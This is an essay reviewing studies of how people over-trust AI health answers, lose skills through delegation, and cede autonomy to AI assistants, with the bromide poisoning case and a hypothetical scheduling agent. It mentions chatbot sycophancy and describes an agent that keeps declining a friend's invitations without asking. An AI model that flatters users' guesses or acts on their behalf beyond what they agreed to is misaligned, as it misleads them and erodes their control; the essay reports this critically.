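In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people without medical training notice inaccurate answers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians reviewed the model's answers, and 44 percent counted as low in accuracy.

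In one experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, each answered by either a doctor or an AI model, without knowing which. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the advice and how willing they were to follow it.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness | Would follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

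Participants accepted inaccurate answers almost as often as accurate ones. The differences in their willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. Shekar and colleagues published a later version of the study in the journal NEJM AI in 2025.

Because the researchers hid the source of the answers, this experiment shows that people missed errors, not that they trusted AI more than doctors. In another experiment, they told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help. The labels mostly made little difference, though people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. Some answers in the "low accuracy" group were doubtful rather than plainly wrong, because most of the physicians had marked them as "maybe" accurate.

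Participants probably trusted the model partly because its answers were fluent. They found both its accurate and its inaccurate answers easier to understand than the doctors' replies, some of which were hurried and full of typing errors. Clear writing helps patients, but it is a poor sign of accuracy because an LLM can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

People notice crude errors more easily than plausible ones. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, most of them in Europe, 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. On average, 75 percent judged a right reply accurate, and 23 percent judged a wrong one accurate. Only 11 percent accepted a reply that told the user to ignore her heartburn because it "is never dangerous", while 36 percent accepted one that attributed a headache with disturbed vision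 to "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The second error is more plausible, and more like the kind a good model would make. Denecke and Gabarron judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician, so the percentages are rough.

Confident wording seemed to have little effect on how confident participants thought the chatbot sounded. On a seven-point scale, they rated right replies 5.4 on average when the wording was confident and 5.3 when it was tentative. Wrong replies averaged 4.0 and 4.1, respectively. Participants may have thought replies sounded more confident when they believed them. The replies also differed in content, and the researchers hadn't checked whether readers noticed the intended difference in tone, so a stronger contrast might have had more effect.

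Agreeing with an AI's conclusion can also make people scrutinize its reasoning less, according to evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). Joan hopes on Friday night that she has only strained a muscle, so she has little desire to question an answer that tells her so. The chatbot may also have taken the idea from her, because LLMs tend to agree too readily with their users. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists this fault, known as sycophancy, among the risks of using LLMs for health information.

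In this invented example, as before, 8 percent of people with Joan's symptoms are having a heart attack. Suppose that when people describe only the pressure, the chatbot reassures 10 percent of those having a heart attack and 70 percent of the rest. After a reassuring answer, Joan's risk is 1.2 percent, which is below the 2 percent threshold for going to hospital. Now suppose she adds that she has pulled a muscle, and that the chatbot reassures 60 percent of people who write this while having a heart attack and 95 percent of the rest. After a reassuring answer, her risk is now 5.2 percent, so she should go. An answer that repeats her own guess is much weaker evidence, though she will probably find it more convincing.

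Checking a chatbot's answer takes effort and usually confirms it. If the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, 19 out of 20 checks will seem like a waste. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* describes how convenient answers may gradually lead people to evaluate them less, which could weaken their ability to judge them. Skipping the check is reasonable for a question about vitamins, but the habit may persist when the question is about chest pain.

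People often couldn't find the error even if they tried, as with Joan's chest pressure. Medical training doesn't always help. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as "highly sensitive". Most of the physicians gave these patients more doses of a drug and judged the drug more effective for them. The physicians' attitudes to AI and views of its reliability made no detectable difference.

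### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People sometimes reject good advice because a machine gave it. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

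In a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore, participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and then received advice. They changed their estimates more when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. The effect was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice.

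The two findings are compatible because appreciation is more likely before people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and aversion is more likely afterwards. The task matters too. People seem less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective questions than for those with a definite answer, though there are exceptions. When Zhou and colleagues asked 500 Americans to compare LLMs with search engines for five kinds of health support, LLMs were consistently preferred only for emotional companionship. Search engines offer little companionship, however, so a comparison with a friend might have given a different result.

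If people lose trust mainly after seeing errors, they may distrust the assistant whose errors are easiest to notice rather than the least reliable one. Joan will probably notice when her agent moves a meeting to the wrong day, and one embarrassing mix-up could lead her to stop using it for scheduling. But she may never find out that a health answer was wrong. If a chatbot dismisses a symptom that goes away on its own, she has no reason to doubt its next answer, even if the first was careless.

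### What users report doing

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people in several countries in May 2024. Sixty-three had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 19.4 percent had cross-checked the information and 48.4 percent had followed the advice. For search engines, 49.5 percent had cross-checked and 63.2 percent had followed the advice.

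The sample of chatbot users is small. The percentages match 12 people who cross-check and 30 who follow the advice, out of 62, so one person presumably didn't answer. If the 62 were a random sample, the true share who cross-check could be from about 11 to 31 percent, and the share who follow the advice from about 36 to 61 percent. The users were also paid survey-takers recruited online, who are probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

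These results only partly support Yun and Bickmore's view that people were cautious. People followed the advice less often, but they also checked it less often, which suggests less caution. Twelve people reported cross-checking, so at least 18 of the 30 who followed the advice did so without reporting a check. This doesn't measure over-reliance, because nobody knows how much of the advice was wrong. Some people may also have asked about things that hardly needed checking, as a third of the chatbot users had asked about diet and a third about fitness.

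Those who did check a chatbot's answer mentioned web searches, medical websites, publications and a podcast. None mentioned asking a clinician, although this was the most common way of checking search engine results.

### The bromide case

In 2025 *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published a report about a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His bromide level was roughly 230 times the normal range, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. He improved with fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic, and was still stable two weeks after he left hospital.

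The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced the salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. Doctors once used bromide as a sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause psychosis.

The blood test and symptoms are good evidence of bromide poisoning, but the evidence about ChatGPT's part is much weaker. The man told his doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, but they never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* quotes the doctors' guess that the suggested swap was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning".

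The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. ChatGPT included bromide in its answer and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This result makes the man's account believable, but it can't show what ChatGPT told him, whether he had mentioned eating the substance, or whether he would have tried it anyway.

He followed dangerous advice if he had asked about food, but if ChatGPT had been describing a cleaning product, he applied a correct answer to the wrong problem. The difference could matter in a lawsuit over harmful advice. Much press coverage ignored the uncertainty about which happened, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says a New York Post headline sensationalised the report.

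On either version, several causes of over-reliance were probably present. The man already wanted to get rid of chloride, so the answer suited his plan. He had studied nutrition in college, which may have made him more confident in his experiment. The harm took time to build up, so he had no warning at first. The online post *ChatGPT caused psychosis via poisoning* points out that Wikipedia's page on bromide poisoning lists psychosis as a possible symptom, so a quick check might have stopped him.

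### Remedies and what they cost

A disclaimer is the easiest remedy to add. Zhou and colleagues compared the usual warning, "AI can make mistakes", with a series of cards that described particular risks and gave examples. Some participants saw cards about general risks and others saw cards about health risks, with or without an explanation of how LLMs produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five health conversations.

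The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health reduced it more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear additional effect. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM (the average was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without). Among people who saw only the usual line, those who understood LLMs least tended to trust them most and feel most confident about when to rely on them.

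The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone became better at rejecting wrong advice. Lower trust can also lead people to reject correct advice or stop using the tool. Because every group saw the short disclaimer or something stronger, the results can't show whether the short one is better than no disclaimer.

Denecke and Gabarron's results give little reason to think that disclaimers make people more likely to seek a second opinion. The share of participants who would seek one ranged from 50 to 89 percent for replies with a disclaimer and from 41 to 88 percent for those without. The highest figure with a disclaimer was for the reply that called heartburn never dangerous, so the bad advice may well have made people wary. Disclaimers take up little space, but people may stop reading them if they appear under every answer.

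A chatbot could state how uncertain it is about each answer. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. Vague wording may not be enough, because tentative replies had little effect on Denecke and Gabarron's participants. A percentage would be clearer, but it helps only if it is lower when the advice is wrong. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's confidence was almost as high for wrong advice as for correct advice. Stating doubt can also discourage people from following good advice. Some of Denecke and Gabarron's participants wrote that words like "probably" had reduced their confidence in the reply.

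Showing sources has a larger and more mixed effect. In the study of doctors using an LLM, the doctors were more likely to follow advice that had a citation, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted advice that corrected their own error 34 percent of the time without a citation and 77 percent with one. But they resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92 percent when it had none. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways too, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

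Suppose 100 people form a view before asking a chatbot. Half of them are right, and the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time for both halves. Then 40 people with a wrong view get right advice, and 10 with a right view get wrong advice. If they react as the doctors did, citations lead about 17 more of the 40 to correct themselves and about 6 more of the 10 to abandon a right view. Citations then do more good than harm unless abandoning a right view is more than three times as harmful as keeping a wrong one, which could easily be the case if the right view was "I should go to hospital". Joan can reduce this risk by checking that the source supports the answer, but that takes time and some medical knowledge.

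People can also commit to a view before they see the advice. Zhou and colleagues report that interfaces designed to make people think first can reduce over-reliance, though the effect varies with the task and the person. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) cites evidence that people who are confident in their first decision rely more on themselves, especially when that decision is right.

The drawback is that people may also defend their mistakes. In the same example, if committing first makes everyone 20 percentage points more likely to keep their original view, it saves 2 of the 10 right views but preserves 8 more of the 40 wrong ones. People couldn't rely on confidence to choose which views to keep, since they often feel certain about wrong judgements of urgency too. For urgent symptoms, a one-sided commitment makes more sense. Joan could decide that if she is already thinking of calling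 an ambulance, no chatbot's answer will stop her. She would then use the chatbot only to decide whether to seek more care, and would have to accept some needless trips.

The last remedy is referral to a clinician, who can examine the patient and order tests. Denecke and Gabarron recommend prompting users to get a second opinion when symptoms are high-risk. A chatbot that adds "see a doctor" to every answer does not help people tell which problems need a doctor, and people who always follow the advice will take up appointments that others need more.

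Referral is also a weaker check if the doctor starts from the chatbot's answer, since wrong AI advice sways doctors too. Joan should describe the pressure in her chest before she mentions that the chatbot's answer was a strained muscle.

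## Skill: does judgement fade when it is not used?

Joan can describe the pressure to her doctor because she has spent 58 years noticing how she feels and telling other people about it. If she asks a chatbot about every ache for the next ten years, she may get worse at noticing and describing how she feels, or at deciding which aches matter. Losing an ability because a machine now does the task is called deskilling.

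People who rely on an assistant may judge badly without it for different reasons. Suppose Joan could once tell from a child's behaviour whether a fever was serious, but has lost that skill. Her nephew, who has always asked a chatbot, never learned it. Her sister still has it but no longer uses it, because asking the chatbot is quicker. If the chatbot is down one night, all three may judge a feverish child badly. But the sister only needs to make an effort, while Joan needs practice and the nephew needs teaching. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know how well each person judged before using the chatbot, and whether they judge better when they have a reason to try.

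### The argument from lost practice

The worry about deskilling rests on three premises:

1. People keep their judgement by practising it.
2. Delegating a decision removes the practice.
3. People still need the judgement, to catch the assistant's errors or to cope without it.

If all three are true, delegation leaves people worse off than they would otherwise be. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, drivers, programmers and people doing sums, so it also matters how closely their tasks resemble Joan's decisions.

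### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that skill fades comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres used the system only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

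Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

At the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. The researchers still found the result after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that busier doctors looked less carefully.

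Detection also fell unevenly, by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 men. The men's drop was small enough to be chance, and the women account for about two thirds of the overall fall. The centre with the highest detection rate beforehand had the largest drop, which may partly reflect an unusually good few months before it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London advises caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

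Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, accept the fall but interpret it differently. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which fits this view, but these growths are too rare for the comparison to be strong evidence.

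Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for such a fast decline. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, had worked with AI for only about three months, and still did many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, they still had the skill but weren't fully using it, and their performance should recover once they stop expecting help.

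A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested roughly this by following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

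| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting level, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes the Polish figure of 0.69, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss of that size, though a smaller one remains possible.

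However, the AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors found more with it, but they were also gaining experience over about two years, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study, which the Polish researchers call hypothesis-generating in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues. The study is a good reason to run better trials, but it is a weak basis for predicting what will happen to patients, who have not practised judging their own health as intensively as these doctors have practised looking for polyps.

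### Drivers who follow directions

Using satellite navigation (GPS) is closer to everyday delegation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, asked 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal about their lifetime GPS use, then tested them in virtual mazes. One maze had 12 paths leading from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids around them. Participants saw two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one held an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Participants who had learned where a path lay among the landmarks could still find the object, but those who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would tend to go wrong.

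Dahmani and Bohbot found that people with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. GPS may weaken the ability, or poor navigators may use GPS more. The researchers favour the first explanation. When they retested 13 of the participants about three years later, those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. They also found that the heavy users had turned to GPS for reasons other than feeling they had a poor sense of direction. But 13 people is a very small sample, and someone can navigate badly without realising it.

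The wider evidence is weaker. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) pooled the existing studies in *GPS use and navigation ability*. They found that GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of one's surroundings and a poorer sense of direction, but had only a limited effect on how well people found their way. They rated 69 percent of the studies at moderate to high risk of bias. PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* describes the associations as very weak. According to *How is GPS used?*, people who depend on GPS also tend to explore less, so some of the difference may come from temperament.

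If the same pattern applied to calendars, Joan would still get to her meetings but would know less about how her week fits together. She would be less likely to notice that her agent had booked the supplier for a market day.

A driver who has lost her sense of direction finds out when her phone dies, but Joan may never find out that she has become worse at judging symptoms, because most symptoms go away whatever she decides.

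### Learning with the answer at hand

People can also fail to acquire a skill because an assistant does the work from the start. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library that none had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. It had not been significantly faster at the tasks, although all 26 of its members finished both and four people in the other group did not.

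What people asked the assistant to do seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

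Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments with adults recruited online. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help until the last three problems, when the researchers took it away. The others worked without AI throughout.

| Last three problems | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI throughout | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI throughout |
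|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping could be due to chance in that experiment.

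In the second experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the last problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who had never had AI. Like the programmers, these participants chose how to use the AI.

People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the gap must have other causes. The group without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 problems that many of the others had handed over, which probably explains part of it. Effort may explain more of it. Participants lost no money by skipping a problem, and Liu and colleagues suggest that work feels harder to people who have just got used to instant answers. The experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, but Liu and colleagues cite a study by Barcaui that found lasting effects among undergraduates after coursework with AI. They also cite one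 by Bastani and colleagues in which GPT-4 lowered high school students' later unaided results in mathematics, though a version designed to tutor them did less harm.

These results are a good reason for students not to ask for answers straight away. They apply less directly to Joan, who asks about her chest pain because she wants to know what to do tonight and isn't trying to learn how to diagnose it.

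### How much practice people lose

The claim that delegation removes practice is weakest for serious illness, because people rarely get to practise judging its symptoms. Joan may feel this kind of pressure in her chest once or twice in her life. She probably learned what she knows about it from a first-aid course or a relative's heart attack, and she could forget it whether or not she uses a chatbot. People also need feedback to learn from practice, and symptoms that pass on their own provide little.

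Defenders of AI assistants can therefore reply that most people have little ability to name illnesses, and so little skill to lose by delegating that task. People seem to have more skill at judging urgency, since the untrained adults in one of the vignette studies recognised 67.5 percent of the emergencies. They also get practice with minor problems. A parent may deal with dozens of colds, fevers and rashes, and usually sees within days how each one turned out.

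Fading is therefore most likely for common, minor decisions, where it does the least harm. It would be more worrying if people judge a rare emergency partly by comparing it with the ordinary aches they have assessed themselves. For example, a parent who has handled 30 fevers may recognise the one that looks different. People may plausibly judge emergencies this way, but none of these experiments tests it.

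Scheduling is different again, because Joan would otherwise do it every day and might well get slower at it if an assistant did it for her. Few people would mind losing that skill as long as they still knew what they wanted their week to be like, and knowing that is more a question of autonomy than of skill.

Another reply is that delegation frees attention for better uses. Joan's agent could save her about 15 minutes a week even if she checks each change, and she may prefer to spend them with her grandchildren. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that such a shift is harmless if people keep the abilities they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They want hospitals to schedule regular work with the AI switched off. Joan would have to arrange her own practice, and she can get some by deciding what she thinks about a minor symptom before she asks the AI.

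An assistant might also teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies without it, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors improved with AI, but the improvement didn't clearly last once they worked without it. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which people did everyday writing, such as a welcoming email, better with AI but no better on their own afterwards. Receiving good answers doesn't seem to teach much by itself. A user who asks why a symptom is worrying, and what change would make it urgent, has a better chance of learning something she can use later.

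### What a user still needs to be able to do

Suppose Joan can recognise 70 of 100 emergencies by herself, and an assistant recognises 80. After years of following the assistant, her own score drops to 55, about the same relative fall as in the Polish study. If she has no assistant in a share u of emergencies, the number she now responds to is

80(1 − u) + 55u.

This is more than 70 as long as u is below 40 percent. Unless she is very often without her phone, she is still better off than before she had the assistant, even though her own judgement has faded.

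But she could also have used the assistant and kept her judgement. Suppose she would then catch half of its 20 misses, but only a quarter once her judgement has faded. She would respond to 90 emergencies with her judgement intact and 85 with it faded, so she does worse by 5 even if the assistant is always available. Something similar may have happened to the Polish doctors. Even with the AI running, they found adenomas less often than before they had it, though this difference could be due to chance.

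To catch such errors, Joan needs to notice a change in her body, because a chatbot can't ask about a pressure she has ignored. She also needs to describe it without leaving out the ache in her jaw, and to know which symptoms call for an ambulance whatever the chatbot answers. She can do this without knowing the names of many illnesses. With her calendar, she needs to know the coming week well enough to see that something is wrong.

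The studies of patients and health knowledge described so far measured some of these abilities, but they don't show how the abilities change over years of delegation. The vignette studies tested how well people judge urgency, and the Oxford trial tested how well they describe symptoms, but neither compared the same people before and after long use of an assistant.

A direct test would randomly assign people to use a health chatbot for a year or more or to do without one. Both groups would judge new cases unaided at the start and at the end. They could also describe a recent illness to a nurse, who would record which details they gave only when asked. Noticing changes in the body is harder to test, because the researchers have to know that a change has occurred. They could have both groups wear a heart monitor and check whether people who also receive alerts become less likely to report palpitations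 during an irregular rhythm. At the end, the researchers could pay half of each group for correct answers. If the chatbot users did worse only when they weren't paid, they would still have their judgement but have stopped using it.

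## Autonomy: whose decision is it?

Paying people for correct answers could show whether Joan still has her judgement, but not whether she uses it to run her own life. Autonomy means governing your life by reasons you accept as your own, and even a skilled person can have little of it. Joan might judge symptoms as well as a nurse and still let an app decide how much of her week goes to exercise, work and friends. Her brother might be unable to read a blood test but know exactly why he wants to be healthy.

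### Kant and Hardwig on relying on others

In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant complained about people who let others think for them. His examples are a book that understands for them, a pastor who has a conscience for them and "a physician who decides my diet". In another translation, he adds that such a person has no need to think "if only I can pay". Someone who pays for a chatbot to make personal decisions is in a fairly similar position.

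Kant blames people for this dependence only when they can reason for themselves but lack the resolution and courage to do it. So he wouldn't blame Joan for asking a doctor to read her heart tracing, which she can't read herself, but he would if she could work out how she wants to eat and let someone tell her because it was easier.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that thinking for oneself is often the less rational course. Suppose a cardiologist has evidence that a drug would lower Joan's risk of stroke. Joan doesn't have this evidence and might not understand it, but she has good reason to believe that the cardiologist has done the necessary work. Hardwig argues that this gives her good reason to believe the drug would lower her risk. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as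 their society learned more. Joan can raise objections, but only someone with the cardiologist's training can judge how good they are. Hardwig concludes that even a patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't read up on the problem and then diagnose himself.

This supports relying on a chatbot only if the chatbot is enough like an expert. Hardwig defines experts by their sustained inquiry into a subject, because outsiders often can't tell whose views are true. A chatbot has no such history of inquiry, so Joan would have to judge it by its test results. Hardwig also assumes that even a lesser expert will do better than a layperson. It is unclear whether this holds for chatbots, since people in the Oxford trial named the right condition less often when they used a chatbot than when they did not.

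He thinks a layperson need not defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, acts in bad faith or gives in to pressure. Joan has similar reasons to doubt an LLM, because it tends to agree with its users and its developer has an interest in keeping her as a customer.

Hardwig restricts his argument to claims for which there is evidence, such as "Less salt would lower Joan's blood pressure." Medical facts alone don't settle whether lower blood pressure is worth giving up her favourite food, because two people could agree on all of them and still choose differently. As a rough test, a choice involves ends if well-informed people would still disagree about it because they care about different things. A physician who decides someone's diet may be choosing means or ends, so Kant and Hardwig can both be right about him.

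Many decisions involve both facts and values. A chatbot that tells someone with chest pressure to go to hospital has in effect decided for them how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless trip. Few people would object when the danger is a possible heart attack, but they might object if the same caution sent them to a doctor with every cold.

### The argument that delegation erodes autonomy

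The argument has three premises:

1. People govern themselves only when they act on reasons they accept.
2. A delegated choice rests on the assistant's estimate of those reasons.
3. Repeated delegation shapes what people come to want.

If the first two are true, a delegated choice is less fully the person's own. If the third is also true, she may gradually lose the point of view that would have led her to object.

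The usual objection to the first premise is that delegating is itself a choice. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines autonomy as a second-order capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and preferences. For example, Joan may want to skip tonight's run but also want not to be someone who skips runs, and the second desire is about the first. By this definition, she stays autonomous when an AI assistant books her meetings, as long as she has thought about the arrangement and stands by it.

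According to the notes for *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, a course at Pomona College in California, Dworkin also rejects the assumption that more choice is always better. Having to decide can itself be a burden, even though nobody has to take an extra option. A prenatal test, for example, can present parents with a decision that earlier generations never faced. Joan's choices are much less serious, but she gives up nothing she values when she stops choosing between two o'clock and half past two.

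This objection defeats the premise as stated, because people can accept reasons for handing a choice over. But Joan's acceptance covers only the kinds of choice she had in mind. When she let the agent manage her calendar, she was probably thinking about suppliers, and she may never have considered whether it should influence which friends she sees.

Against the second premise, defenders point out that doctors and secretaries also act on estimates of what people want. A secretary who has worked for Joan for ten years guesses her preferences all day, and nobody thinks Joan has lost her autonomy, so an estimate by itself is no threat. But a doctor generally has to ask for a patient's consent, even if the doctor could predict the answer perfectly. Except where others are in severe danger, a doctor may not carry out a substantial procedure on a competent adult without her informed and voluntary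 consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. This holds even if the procedure would help her and she had repeatedly agreed to it before changing her mind.

A secretary doesn't need formal consent for each meeting, but she may notice that Joan sounded sorry when she declined an invitation. An agent that learns from a log of accepted and declined meetings has a record of Joan's answer but not of how she sounded.

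The reply to the third premise is that people can review what an assistant does and switch it off. This works well for a single bad choice but less well for a gradual change, because Joan reviews the assistant with whatever preferences she has at the time. If a year of advice has made her care less about evenings out, she may approve of a year of quiet evenings.

Marriages, jobs and books also change what people want, and we don't usually count that as a loss of autonomy, so change alone can't be the problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that autonomous choices must express an "authentic" self, but others doubt that such a self exists. A more modest test is whether Joan would object if she learned how the change came about. She might be delighted that a coach had taught her to enjoy walking, but upset that she had lost touch with a friend because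 an agent kept declining the invitations.

### An old friend, a bedtime and a treatment

Suppose Joan's friend Ruth invites her to supper every month. The past ten months have been hard at the garden centre, and Joan has declined eight of the ten invitations. An agent that learns from this record will predict another refusal each month, and if her habits stay the same, it will be right 80 percent of the time. But if it always takes the most likely action, it will decline all of the next ten invitations, including the two Joan would have accepted.

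If the agent counts its own refusals as Joan's, she now appears to have declined 18 of 20 invitations. Its estimate that she will refuse rises from 80 to 90 percent, even though she hasn't made any new decisions.

The act-or-ask rule may not prevent this. If the agent treats a wrongly declined supper as no worse than a wrongly moved supplier meeting, it needs only 80 percent confidence to act while Joan is serving a customer, so it can soon decline without asking. The rule counts each missed supper separately, so it leaves out the risk that Ruth will stop inviting Joan after a year of refusals and the friendship will be lost.

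Joan may also dislike how often she declines. She says no because she is tired, but she wishes she saw more of Ruth. In Dworkin's terms, the agent has learned her first-order preference but not her second-order one.

People who make decisions for patients face a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, under the substituted judgment standard they try to reconstruct the patient's own view of her interests, while the "best interests" standard allows a more generic view. They have to do this because the patient can't decide for herself. Joan can, so after the third refusal the agent could tell her that she hasn't seen Ruth since March and ask whether to accept next time. That would take her a minute or two a few times a year.

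In the second case, Joan has asked a health coach to improve her sleep. On Thursdays she sings in a choir and goes to the pub afterwards, and her watch shows that she then sleeps 50 minutes less than on other nights. The coach advises her to go straight home. This may well help her sleep, but it would raise her average by only about 7 minutes a night. The coach gives no weight to her enjoyment of the pub because nothing measures it.

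When the coach suggests a cooler bedroom or less coffee, it is choosing means to a goal that Joan set. It starts choosing her goals for her when its advice involves giving up something else she cares about and it makes that trade-off itself. Joan presumably wants to sleep well partly so that she can enjoy evenings like Thursday's. The coach could report the 50 minutes and let her decide, or she could tell it to leave Thursdays alone.

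In the third case, Joan's 82-year-old aunt has advanced cancer. With chemotherapy, she can expect to live about 14 months, with frequent nausea and hospital visits. With comfort care alone, she can expect about 9 months, most of them at home. She asks a chatbot whether to choose comfort care.

Let a comfortable month count as 1, and let w be the value to her of a month on chemotherapy. Chemotherapy is the better choice when 14w > 9, or when w is above about 0.64. The figures of 14 and 9 months are medical estimates, and Hardwig's argument gives her good reason to accept them from her doctors. But medical knowledge can't supply w. A chatbot that recommends comfort has assumed that w is below about 0.64, probably without telling her. The formula itself could also be wrong for her. If her granddaughter is getting married in 11 months, she may care much more about living until the wedding than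 about the total value of her months.

She may still want a recommendation. People often ask their doctors what the doctor would do in their place, and someone who is exhausted and frightened can reasonably want an answer rather than another list of considerations. A chatbot could ask what she most wants to be able to do in the time she has, and then explain which treatment suits each possible answer. If it recommends one, it should state what it has assumed about her priorities so she can correct it.

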